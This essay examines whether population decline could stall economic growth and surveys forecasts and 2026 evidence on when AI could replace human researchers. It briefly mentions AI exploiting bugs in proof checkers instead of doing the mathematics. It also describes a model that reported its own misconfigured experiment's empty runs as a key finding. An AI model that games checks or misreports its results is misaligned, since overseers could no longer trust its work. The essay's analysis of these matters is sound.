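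Better institutions might make each researcher more productive. One reader of Hanson's post thought that, with much better support for innovators, a world with a tenth of today's population could produce more innovation than now. A tenfold gain in productivity would offset a tenfold fall in population, which would take 230 years at a decline of 1 percent a year. But effective research effort would only stay constant, and growth would still slow as ideas got harder to find. Another reader pointed out that the Renaissance followed the Black Death, but conceded that it was not mainly a burst of technology. Europe's population also eventually recovered.

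More schooling has the same limitation as a one-time improvement in institutions. To offset a falling population permanently, schooling would have to keep making each generation more skilled than the last, and Jones knows of no evidence that it does. Campaigners at Population Connection cite experts who argue that greater investment in each child can more than compensate for a smaller workforce. That may well be true of output for a generation or two.

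With fewer people, each person would also have more machines and natural resources. The extra machines would not help for long, because machines wear out at 3 to 5 percent a year or more, while the population would shrink by perhaps 1 percent a year. Land does not wear out, but Eden and Kuruc point out in *The long run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* that sharing resources among fewer people raises the level of income, whereas innovation raises its growth.

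### Why the deadline is a range of dates

Jones's formula can turn a population peak into a date for stagnation. Suppose research effort peaks together with the population and then falls 1 percent a year, and income is still growing 2 percent a year at the peak. In the semi-endogenous model, growth then falls below different thresholds in these years:

| Growth of income per person falls below | Population peaks in 2056 | Population peaks in 2084 |
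|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 2092 | 2120 |
| 0.1 percent | 2187 | 2215 |
| 0.05 percent | 2244 | 2272 |

The choice of threshold affects these dates more than the choice of projection does. The model also matters. If ideas do not get harder to find, growth stays above 0.5 percent until 2195, even with the earlier peak. All these dates would be earlier if research effort peaked before the population or if growth had already slowed by then. They would be later if a larger share of people went into research, or if the population shrank more slowly, as the UN expects for the rest of this century.

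Falling population alone is therefore unlikely to bring growth near zero by 2100. It could make growth slow by then, which is closer to what MacAskill describes as "tending towards stagnation" than to stagnation itself.

### How a shrinking research force slows AI

Even after growth had almost stopped, AI that could replace human researchers could restart it. But people would have to develop that AI first, which would take longer with fewer researchers. Forecasts that extrapolate today's pace of AI progress don't account for this delay.

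Hanson's formula gives a rough idea of the delay in a scenario where AI needs a certain number of years' worth of innovation at the old pace, and the economy starts shrinking in 30 years and then halves every 60 years.

| Years until AI at the old pace | Years until AI with the decline |
|---|---|
| 30 | 30 |
| 45 | 51 |
| 60 | about 100 |
| 70 | about 208 |
| 80 | Never |

A modest delay in the original forecast can thus become a delay of centuries. If the required innovation exceeds the 73 years' worth that remain, the failure is permanent. Hanson thought reaching human-level AI in time would be "quite a challenge", since developers must also work out the practical details and bring costs down. He added that policies to slow AI would make it harder.

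The table probably exaggerates the delay, because it assumes that AI research shrinks along with everything else. AI employs a small part of the world's researchers, and a society short of workers would have good reason to move more people into it. Adding people across the whole supply chain would be harder, since AI also depends on advances in chips and on an economy large enough to pay for them. None of this affects a forecast that AI will replace researchers before the 2050s, unless the number of researchers peaks well before the population does.

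## Forecasts of when AI could replace human researchers

A falling population would probably take until the 2090s or later to push growth at the frontier below 0.5 percent a year. Most forecasters expect AI to match human researchers before then. The probability of stagnation depends on the chance that AI does so only after growth has fallen that far, or never. That chance is hard to work out from the single dates that forecasters usually quote.

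### How to read an AI timeline

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the years in which the AI might arrive. Forecasters usually state it as cumulative probabilities, the chances that the AI will exist by certain dates. Suppose someone gives 10 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2045 and 80 percent by 2100. The median is 2045, the date by which arrival is as likely as not. The chance of arrival between 2045 and 2100 is 80 − 50 = 30 percent. The remaining 20 percent, the late tail, is the chance that the AI arrives after 2100 or never.

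If 2045 passes without the AI, only the 30 and the 20 percent remain, and the forecaster must scale them up to total 100. The chance of AI by 2100 is then 60 percent, and the chance of no AI by then doubles from 20 to 40 percent.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are lopsided, because it cannot arrive in the past but can arrive very late. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting powerful AI soon. Kokotajlo thinks AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is most likely to arrive in 2028, but he gives only a 27 percent chance that it will exist by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a more than 10 percent chance that it will arrive after 2050.

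Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, attributes part of the long tail to an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and the number of people working on AI. Both are growing fast now, but if that growth doesn't produce the AI being forecast, each later year adds less progress than the years before it.

### The forecasts behind the 2022 estimates

When MacAskill and Lifland gave their stagnation estimates, the best-known forecast was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, usually called Bio Anchors. It estimates when somebody could afford to train an AI model the size of a human brain on the hardest tasks people do. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) explains the method for lay readers.

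Cotra estimates how much computation a brain performs, then assumes that the AI model would have to be about ten times larger because it may be less efficient. The cost of training depends on the model's size and the length of the tasks it practices. A model learns by trial and error, and a million attempts at an hour-long task take far more computation than a million attempts at a one-second task. For tasks that take days or months of thought, training would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra then projects cheaper computing, better algorithms and training budgets that rise beyond a trillion dollars, and expects transformative AI to become likely once the budget covers the cost of training.

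Reviewers argued most about the length of tasks. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay one sentence at a time, without practicing on whole essays. If research also breaks down into short steps, training would cost much less than Cotra assumed.

Cotra's result was a chance of about 50 percent by 2050, according to Davidson, or by 2055 in Karnofsky's summary. Both give about 80 percent by 2100. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra assigned 10 percent, by judgment rather than calculation, to the possibility that all her comparisons with biology fall far short of the computation needed. This 10 percent may account for half of the remaining 20 percent. Even one very demanding comparison, which requires as much computation as all animals performed over the course of evolution, gives a 50 percent chance by 2100. Lifland used this result as a soft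 lower bound for his own forecast.

Cotra warned in the draft that it was probably too cautious about dates more than 50 years away, because somebody may well find a more efficient method than brute force in that time. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. In the Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander credits the report with predicting the AI boom but no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible.

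In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson forecast when AGI would arrive without considering what AI had already achieved. He defined AGI as AI that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He used reference classes (groups of comparable past cases) to estimate how often ambitious research projects succeed, then lowered the chance because the AI field had not produced AGI since it began in 1956.

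The calculation chains together the chances of failure in successive years, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative Priors* sets out. For example, suppose the chance of success was 1 in 300 in the field's first year and 1 in (300 + n) after n years of failure. By the end of 2021 the field had failed for 65 years, so its chance in 2022 was 1 in 365. The chance of failing every year from 2022 to 2100 is

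364/365 × 365/366 × … × 442/443 = 364/443 = 82 percent

That leaves an 18 percent chance of AGI by 2100. The same method gives 4 percent by 2036. Open Philanthropy reported Davidson's central estimates as 20 percent by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35 percent, and 8 percent by 2036. Davidson's 2036 estimate is twice the one in the example because Davidson also counted growth in research effort and computing as extra attempts.

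The 20 percent estimate is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about AI except its age. As a forecast, it was too low even in 2021 because it left out most of the evidence. Davidson later modeled how much computation it would take to train AGI, much as Cotra had done. With his own estimates as inputs, the model's *Monte Carlo analysis* gives an 89 percent chance that AI will be able to automate the whole economy before 2100. This figure does not account for the possibility that the model is wrong.

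Surveys of AI researchers gave forecasts closer to Cotra's than to those from Davidson's reference classes. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reported a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence between 2040 and 2050, rising to 90 percent by 2075. Three surveys between 2017 and 2019 gave medians of 2060, 2061 and 2068.

Samotsvety (2022) estimated an 81 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100 by taking forecasts from 11 members, dropping the highest and lowest, and computing the geometric mean of the remaining odds. The individual forecasts ranged from 45 to 99.5 percent, so the probability they left for it not arriving by then ranged from 0.5 to 55 percent. Even if members agreed on everything else about stagnation, their overall probabilities of it could have differed by a factor of about 100.

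In Cold Takes' *Where AI forecasting stands today* (2021), Karnofsky put the chance at about two thirds by 2100, which was lower than Cotra's estimate. Of these forecasts, only Davidson's reference classes gave a chance as low as the 33 percent that Lifland inferred for MacAskill.

### What forecasters expect now

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds that all five groups of forecasters it reviewed have shortened their timelines since then, though it considers none of the groups especially reliable.

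*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart et al., 2025) reports the newest large survey of AI researchers with published results, conducted in 2023. The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. On a separate question about when machines could fully automate every occupation, the median was 2116, down from 2164.

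Those two answers are hard to reconcile, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), attributes the gap to the time companies need to put AI to use. But AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* describes both questions as about what is feasible. The 69-year gap therefore more likely means that many researchers have no firm date in mind and that their answers depend on how the question is framed. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to the two questions, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

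Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, have shifted much further. Within five years, the average forecast for AGI went from about 50 years away to about five years away, according to a chart that Ord reproduces. In October 2022, the site's median for its stricter definition of AGI was still 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts also shifted for definitions that include robotics. Users choose which questions to answer, so people who are excited about AI may be overrepresented.

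The most useful recent forecast for a question about 2100 is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercial AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Panelists then gave dates, assuming this happens.

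The median date was 2050, which is easy to mistake for the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. It applies only to the 80 percent of futures in which AGI arrives before 2100, so each probability has to shrink by a fifth:

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance | Chance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25 percent | 20 percent | 80 percent |
| 2050 | 50 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
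| 2065 | 75 percent | 60 percent | 40 percent |
| 2100 | 100 percent | 80 percent | 20 percent |

The overall chance does not reach 50 percent until around 2057. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Superforecasters on the panel also gave 80 percent, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

The panel may have been too cautious about the near future. The 2026 survey also asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of that year. Experts said 3.4 hours, and a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters had expected somewhat more progress on benchmarks in 2025 than there was. Errors of this size justify moving the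 median forecast by some years, but they are weak evidence about the chance that AGI never comes.

The AI Futures Project forecasts earlier dates than any of these groups. Its first milestone is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In its summer 2026 update, the project added a method based on how much AI speeds programmers up. Kokotajlo estimates that they work twice as fast with AI as without it, that the gain (the speedup minus 1) doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speedup of 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. On these estimates, the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

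The present speedup is hard to measure, but it has little effect on the date. If the speedup is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the gain needs 8.9 doublings and the milestone comes in early 2030. Steady doubling is a much bigger assumption, and this simple calculation cannot test it. One of Kokotajlo's co-authors found the full model overconfident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent, and by January 2035 from nearly 90 to 80 percent.

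In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was December 2030, and Lifland's was January 2035. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows that both forecasts have changed considerably. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was about 2050 in the summer of 2022, shortly before he put the chance of stagnation at 5 percent. It reached 2031 in April 2025 and then moved almost four years later. By April 2026, both had shortened their forecasts for the automated coder again, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028.

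The project's current forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Anyone using them to estimate the chance of stagnation also has to account for the chance of such a slowdown.

### The case for long timelines

Forecasts that count as long are now much shorter than they used to be. In *AI Timelines*, a debate from 2023, Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, gave a median estimate of 40 years until AI could do 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Cotra's median was 13 years and Kokotajlo's was 4. Ord now cites Erdil as a good example of someone with long timelines, with a median of 2045 for full automation of remote work. That is earlier than 2056, the earliest of the projected dates for the peak in world population.

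One argument for longer timelines is that benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. Epoch AI's review points out that people can expect the same rapid progress on benchmarks and still disagree about when AI will match humans, because some put less weight on benchmark scores. The argument is especially strong for research, because most benchmark questions have a known answer, whereas a researcher has to decide which questions are worth a year of work.

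Karnofsky also sees a difficulty with training, because a model needs a huge number of attempts at a task and a research project may take months to show whether it worked. Arranging enough attempts could be prohibitively hard even for a company that can afford the computing power. AI might get around this by learning research in short steps, much as it can learn to write essays by practising on sentences. If it cannot, AI could become excellent at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer quickly, long before it can run a research program in biology.

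Both arguments are good reasons to expect AI in the 2040s or 2050s instead of around 2030, but a delay past 2100 would require much longer-lasting problems. Alexander writes that forecasts of distant dates now come mostly from people who expect the current approach to AI to fail completely. In response to a similar argument, Karnofsky writes that the need for a breakthrough would cause a long delay only if AI scientists couldn't achieve it in the coming decades. His reply is fairly convincing because more than 70 years remain until 2100 and the field has far more money and talent than in 2021. It would be weaker if the money had run out after a failed boom and the number of scientists was falling.

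Politics could also cause a very long delay. Countries might stop AI development before it reaches the level of a human researcher, in which case the technology would never arrive. They might also develop it and then forbid its use. That possibility belongs in the probability of stagnation with AI, so including it in the late tail of the arrival forecasts too would count it twice.

### Which milestone comes closest

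None of these forecasts is about research-replacing AI as such. Some of the milestones should come before it and some after.

| Milestone | What it requires | Compared with research-replacing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | AI replaces programmers at an AI company | Earlier |
| Automated AI research | AI does all the work of AI researchers | Probably earlier |
| Karnofsky's definition | AI automates all human activities needed to speed up science and technology | Closest, perhaps slightly later |
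| The expert panel's AGI | AI outperforms strong professionals in all non-physical jobs, at up to five times the cost | Could be either |
| Human-level machine intelligence | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Later |
| Full automation of labor | Machines can do every occupation | Later |
| Transformative AI, as Cotra defines it | World output grows 20 to 30 percent a year | Later |

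Karnofsky's definition fits best because it concerns research directly. It still requires more than is needed to prevent stagnation, since AI that did half of all research could make up for a large fall in the number of human researchers. Ord uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that is, among other things, doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. This definition also concerns research, but it requires much more than keeping growth at its present rate.

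Forecasts of automated AI research are the easiest to misuse, because they predict early dates and their name can suggest that they cover research in general. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, while much of chemistry, medicine and engineering requires physical experiments. Automated AI research might lead quickly to AI that can also do this other research, but experts disagree about this. *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (METR, 2025) describes significant disagreement about whether automating AI research would transform the economy. It covers a pilot survey of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters, which METR, an organization that tests AI models, conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute.

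The forecast of AGI as judged by an expert panel is harder to relate to the date when AI could replace researchers. The definition requires skill at sales and law, which an AI would not need to replace researchers, and the panel would have to agree that AGI exists, which could take years. These requirements make the forecast too late. But the definition leaves out physical work and compares AI with strong professionals, not with the small number of scientists who make the most important discoveries, so the forecast could also be too early. The requirements that make it too late seem likely to matter more, if only because AI could direct human technicians in a laboratory.

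### Why the late tail matters more than the median

A forecast's median can move by decades without affecting the probability of stagnation. Suppose AI must be able to replace human researchers by 2100 to prevent stagnation. Two forecasters with medians of 2035 and 2050 could both put the chance that it comes too late at 20 percent, while a third, whose median is also 2050, could put it at only 5 percent.

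Something like this has happened since 2020. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports their answers, which are included in the table.

| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Left after 2050 | Left after 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | About 50 percent | About 20 percent |
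| Davidson, reference classes | 2021 | AGI | Not stated | 80 percent |
| Samotsvety | 2022 | Transformative AI | Not stated | 19 percent |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | AGI, according to Bostrom | 79 percent | 25 percent |
| AI researchers | 2023 | All tasks or occupations | About 80 percent (2048) | About 20 percent (2103) |
| Expert panel | 2026 | AGI | 60 percent | 20 percent |
| Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | Not stated | More than 10 percent |

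Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AGI a 21 percent chance of arriving by 2050, while those on the 2026 panel gave it about a 40 percent chance by 2047. The chance that AGI would not arrive by 2100 fell only from 25 to 20 percent. The comparison is rough because the definitions and forecasters differ, but it suggests that recent progress has made forecasters expect AGI sooner without making them much more certain that it will arrive this century.

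Forecasters who give an 80 percent chance that AI will replace human researchers in time to prevent stagnation may be reasonable to keep some doubt, because the evidence that such AI will arrive in the 2030s is weaker evidence that nothing will block it permanently. They may also choose 80 percent out of habit, since it is a round number and few of them have had reason to think hard about whether 90 or 95 percent would be better. The choice matters a great deal for the probability of stagnation, because raising the estimate from 80 to 90 percent halves the chance that AI comes too late, from 20 to 10 percent.

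Even the people with the shortest timelines give some probability to much later dates. A reader of Ord's essay noted that Kokotajlo's forecast for superintelligence, which is AI far beyond human ability, runs from 2027 at the 10th percentile to 2195 at the 90th. Lifland's runs from 2028 to 2165. Both therefore give a more than 10 percent chance that superintelligence arrives after 2100, although superintelligence is a harder milestone than replacing researchers.

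The probability that AGI has not arrived also matters beyond 2100, because a falling population would take until late in the next century to bring growth below 0.1 percent. In the expert panel's forecast, this probability falls from 40 percent in 2065 to 20 percent in 2100. If it kept halving every 35 years, it would be only about 4 percent in 2187. It would stay much closer to 20 percent if most of the experts who doubt that AGI will arrive by 2100 think it will never arrive.

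A shrinking research force could also delay AI that can replace human researchers. AI Impacts deliberately excluded this possibility from its survey of AI researchers by telling respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". That assumption is sensible for a forecast of the 2040s, but it would probably be false by the 22nd century if AI still couldn't replace researchers.

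## How much research AI already does

Research-replacing AI does not exist as of December 2026, but AI already does some parts of research much earlier than experts expected. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, came on November 20, 2026. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that such a proof might come in 2050 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Superforecasters had given a 10 percent chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year.

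Besides proving theorems, research requires choosing questions, running experiments where reasoning can't settle them, and putting the results to use. AI has become extremely good at answering questions that people have stated precisely and whose answers a computer can check, but the evidence that it can do these other parts of research is much weaker.

### Solving problems that people posed

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n, so that for any fixed ε above zero it eventually stays below n^(1+ε). OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the exact result is that for some fixed ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such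 pairs.

An OpenAI model solved the problem with little human help. Lijie Chen ran the model, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the result, and the paper lists OpenAI as its only author. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called this the first result produced autonomously by AI that was exciting in itself.

The model used known tools, though apparently nobody had applied them to this problem before. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes experts who said that a proof of the conjecture would have been richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually need new insights that help elsewhere. One of them, Jacob Tsimerman, said that AI can try every known method and keep going for longer than a person without getting overwhelmed. The lack of new tools matters less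 for stagnation than it might seem, because much human research also consists of applying known methods in new places. AI that could do this in every field would replace a lot of researchers.

AI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had used for more than 25 years to argue that various problems are hard. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. It held that, for some constant δ above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. OpenAI released a refutation with a computer-checked proof on October 26. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

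Anthropic published its own refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The exponent in the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than n. By the company's account, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Anthropic has an interest in giving this account, but OpenAI's separate refutation makes a lucky accident unlikely. "No human input" also refers only to finding the algorithm, because people had formulated the hypothesis long before. The algorithm may have little practical use, since its running time can grow more slowly than every exponential and still be too long for any formula an engineer wants to solve.

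The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took more human guidance. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers occur. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had planned since his student days to try to prove it and had learned many of the tools he thought he might need. In a statement released with the proof, he writes that he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and that he found the right version of that setting for the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, Claude suggested how long to make a chain of constructions called theta lifts that the proof uses. For a sum over the whole numbers up to X, the chain has √X links, a choice Alpöge expects to astonish other mathematicians. His timeline begins on October 6, about six weeks before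 the release.

AI can now produce many less famous results without an expert guiding it. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a round-up of reactions, Quanta Magazine's reporter contrasts Alpöge's months of guidance with the 377 results that OpenAI released together in October, most of them from a single prompt. Williams puts the number of results at 706.

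Even proofs that AI finds alone can depend heavily on recent human work. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. It had started work a week earlier, on September 1, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). But Scientific American reported that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had originally developed the proof's approach. The computer scientist Henry Yuen says in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that GPT-5.5 made little progress when he tried it on a problem his 2016 paper had left open. About a month later, OpenAI had a proof that started where that paper stopped.

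If AI can only finish research that people have begun, a decline in the number of human researchers would eventually leave it with less to finish. It is too early to tell whether AI has this limitation. Human researchers also build on each other's work, and AI results have already become starting points for new research. Alpöge credits some of OpenAI's earlier results with helping him see how the Riemann hypothesis might be solved.

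### Choosing the problems

People chose the targets in nearly all these cases. Alpöge praises the "good taste" of the people behind OpenAI's mathematical results. In July 2026 he used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem in algebra, after Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

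A partial exception came in August, when Claude was asked to try the Riemann hypothesis. It failed but found a related result that nobody had requested. Anthropic says Claude offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Noticing that a failed attempt has produced something worth publishing is part of a researcher's judgment, although people had chosen the general topic.

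Mathematics has so many precisely stated open problems that AI could work on them for years without choosing a problem itself. Few other fields have so many, so success on famous conjectures is weak evidence that AI could run a research program in chemistry or medicine.

A problem's fame is also a poor guide to how much solving it will raise incomes. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true and had worked out its consequences in hundreds of papers and books, so confirming it gives engineers almost nothing new, though the proof may contain ideas with wider uses. In terms of the growth law, these results are evidence that machines can supply research effort, R, but they have hardly raised the level of technology, A.

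### Checking results and understanding them

Mathematics suits AI partly because computers can check proofs. Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, after a version in ordinary mathematical prose had passed 250,000 pages. A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs checked the proof itself.

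People had built most of what made this check trustworthy. Joachim Breitner had just finished one of the programs, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics, though Breitner has never seen one do so unasked. AI also helps check human work. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

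A proof can be correct without anyone understanding it. Alpöge admits that he has not mastered much of the mathematics in his own proof, and he expects to spend time simplifying and explaining it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have done this for a weaker result from October, but not for other recent AI proofs. Whether the lack of explanations slows progress depends on who does the next piece of research. AI may be able to build directly on a proof too long for any person to read, but human mathematicians need an explanation first, so producing explanations could become the slowest part of their work.

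Outside mathematics and programming, researchers rarely have a tool like Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically. A computer cannot certify that a new drug is safe, and trials in patients take years no matter how quickly someone designed the molecule.

### A disputed discovery in biology

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. The agents worked about 20,000 hours in total, as many as a full-time researcher works in ten years, although an agent may achieve much more or much less in an hour than a person does.

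Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the credit. He told CNN, in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied, in the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

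The dispute makes it hard to use the case as evidence of AI choosing or directing research. If people told the agents where to look, the discovery mainly shows that AI can search very fast. That would still be useful in biology, which has far more DNA data than people can read.

The discovery did not include laboratory work. In early October nobody knew what the enzymes do. Finding out will take experiments on cells or proteins, and turning the enzymes into a medical tool would take many more. An AI that finds a thousand such systems in a week could leave laboratories with centuries of work unless it also made experiments faster.

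### Epoch AI's test on its own work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested models on work its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, analyzing data and designing graphics. Epoch grades each piece of work against the same list of requirements it would use for an employee. The score is the percentage of requirements met, and at 100 percent Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

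The follow-up published in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026), found that none of the six models tested met the standard for staff on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

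The mistakes were often errors of judgment. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A human researcher could make the same error, but would probably become suspicious when so many runs came back empty. In the November study's research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which suggests that a second AI could not reliably replace a human supervisor.

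No model passed any task, but this is less damning than it sounds, because AI will always fail every task in a test that drops tasks once AI can do them. Hong and colleagues had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

Still, the same companies' models score far higher on mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematical problems. Scores are much lower on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and web apps, at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects when the index came out,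 and that Claude Fable 5 later succeeded on 15.8 percent.

| Test | What the score measures | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | Problems solved | GPT-6 Astra | 98 percent |
| Epoch's work tasks, October | Rubric items met | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | 65 percent each |
| Epoch's work tasks, November | Rubric items met | Claude Fable 5.2 | 82 percent |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects done as well as by a professional | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 percent |

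The percentages measure different things, so the gaps between them have no exact meaning, but they fit a pattern in which AI does best on tasks with a definite answer. Even between mathematics and programming, the ranking of models changes. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record on mathematics benchmarks but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

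Epoch's test covers one small organization whose research happens almost entirely on computers, so it cannot show how AI would do in a laboratory. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, rates AI more favorably on similar work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) finds Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He points out that this comparison leaves out the physical world and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is just one task among many.

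### Speeding researchers up without replacing them

AI work that fails Epoch's standard can still save researchers time. Suppose an analysis takes a researcher ten hours, but checking and repairing an AI's version takes four. The researcher could then finish two and a half times as many analyses in the same time, although the AI could not produce a reliable one alone.

AI that only assists people multiplies human effort instead of adding to it:

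R = m × human effort

where m is the speedup. If m stays constant, research effort shrinks as fast as the number of researchers does. Like better schooling or institutions, a one-time speedup would only postpone the decline. A doubling would buy about 70 years if the number of researchers fell 1 percent a year. To stop the decline, m must keep rising, or AI must do research without people. A measured speedup is therefore evidence about how long stagnation might take to arrive, and says much less about whether AI could prevent it.

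AI companies seem likely to show large speedups, because their researchers work on computers and have the newest models. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*, a news commentary from June 2026, says that Anthropic's researchers use its models to automate much of their work, but it gives no measurement. OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to a post by its chief executive quoted in MIRI's *Erdos Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026). These goals don't show how fast its researchers work now. Kokotajlo's estimate that programmers work twice as fast with AI is partly a guess.

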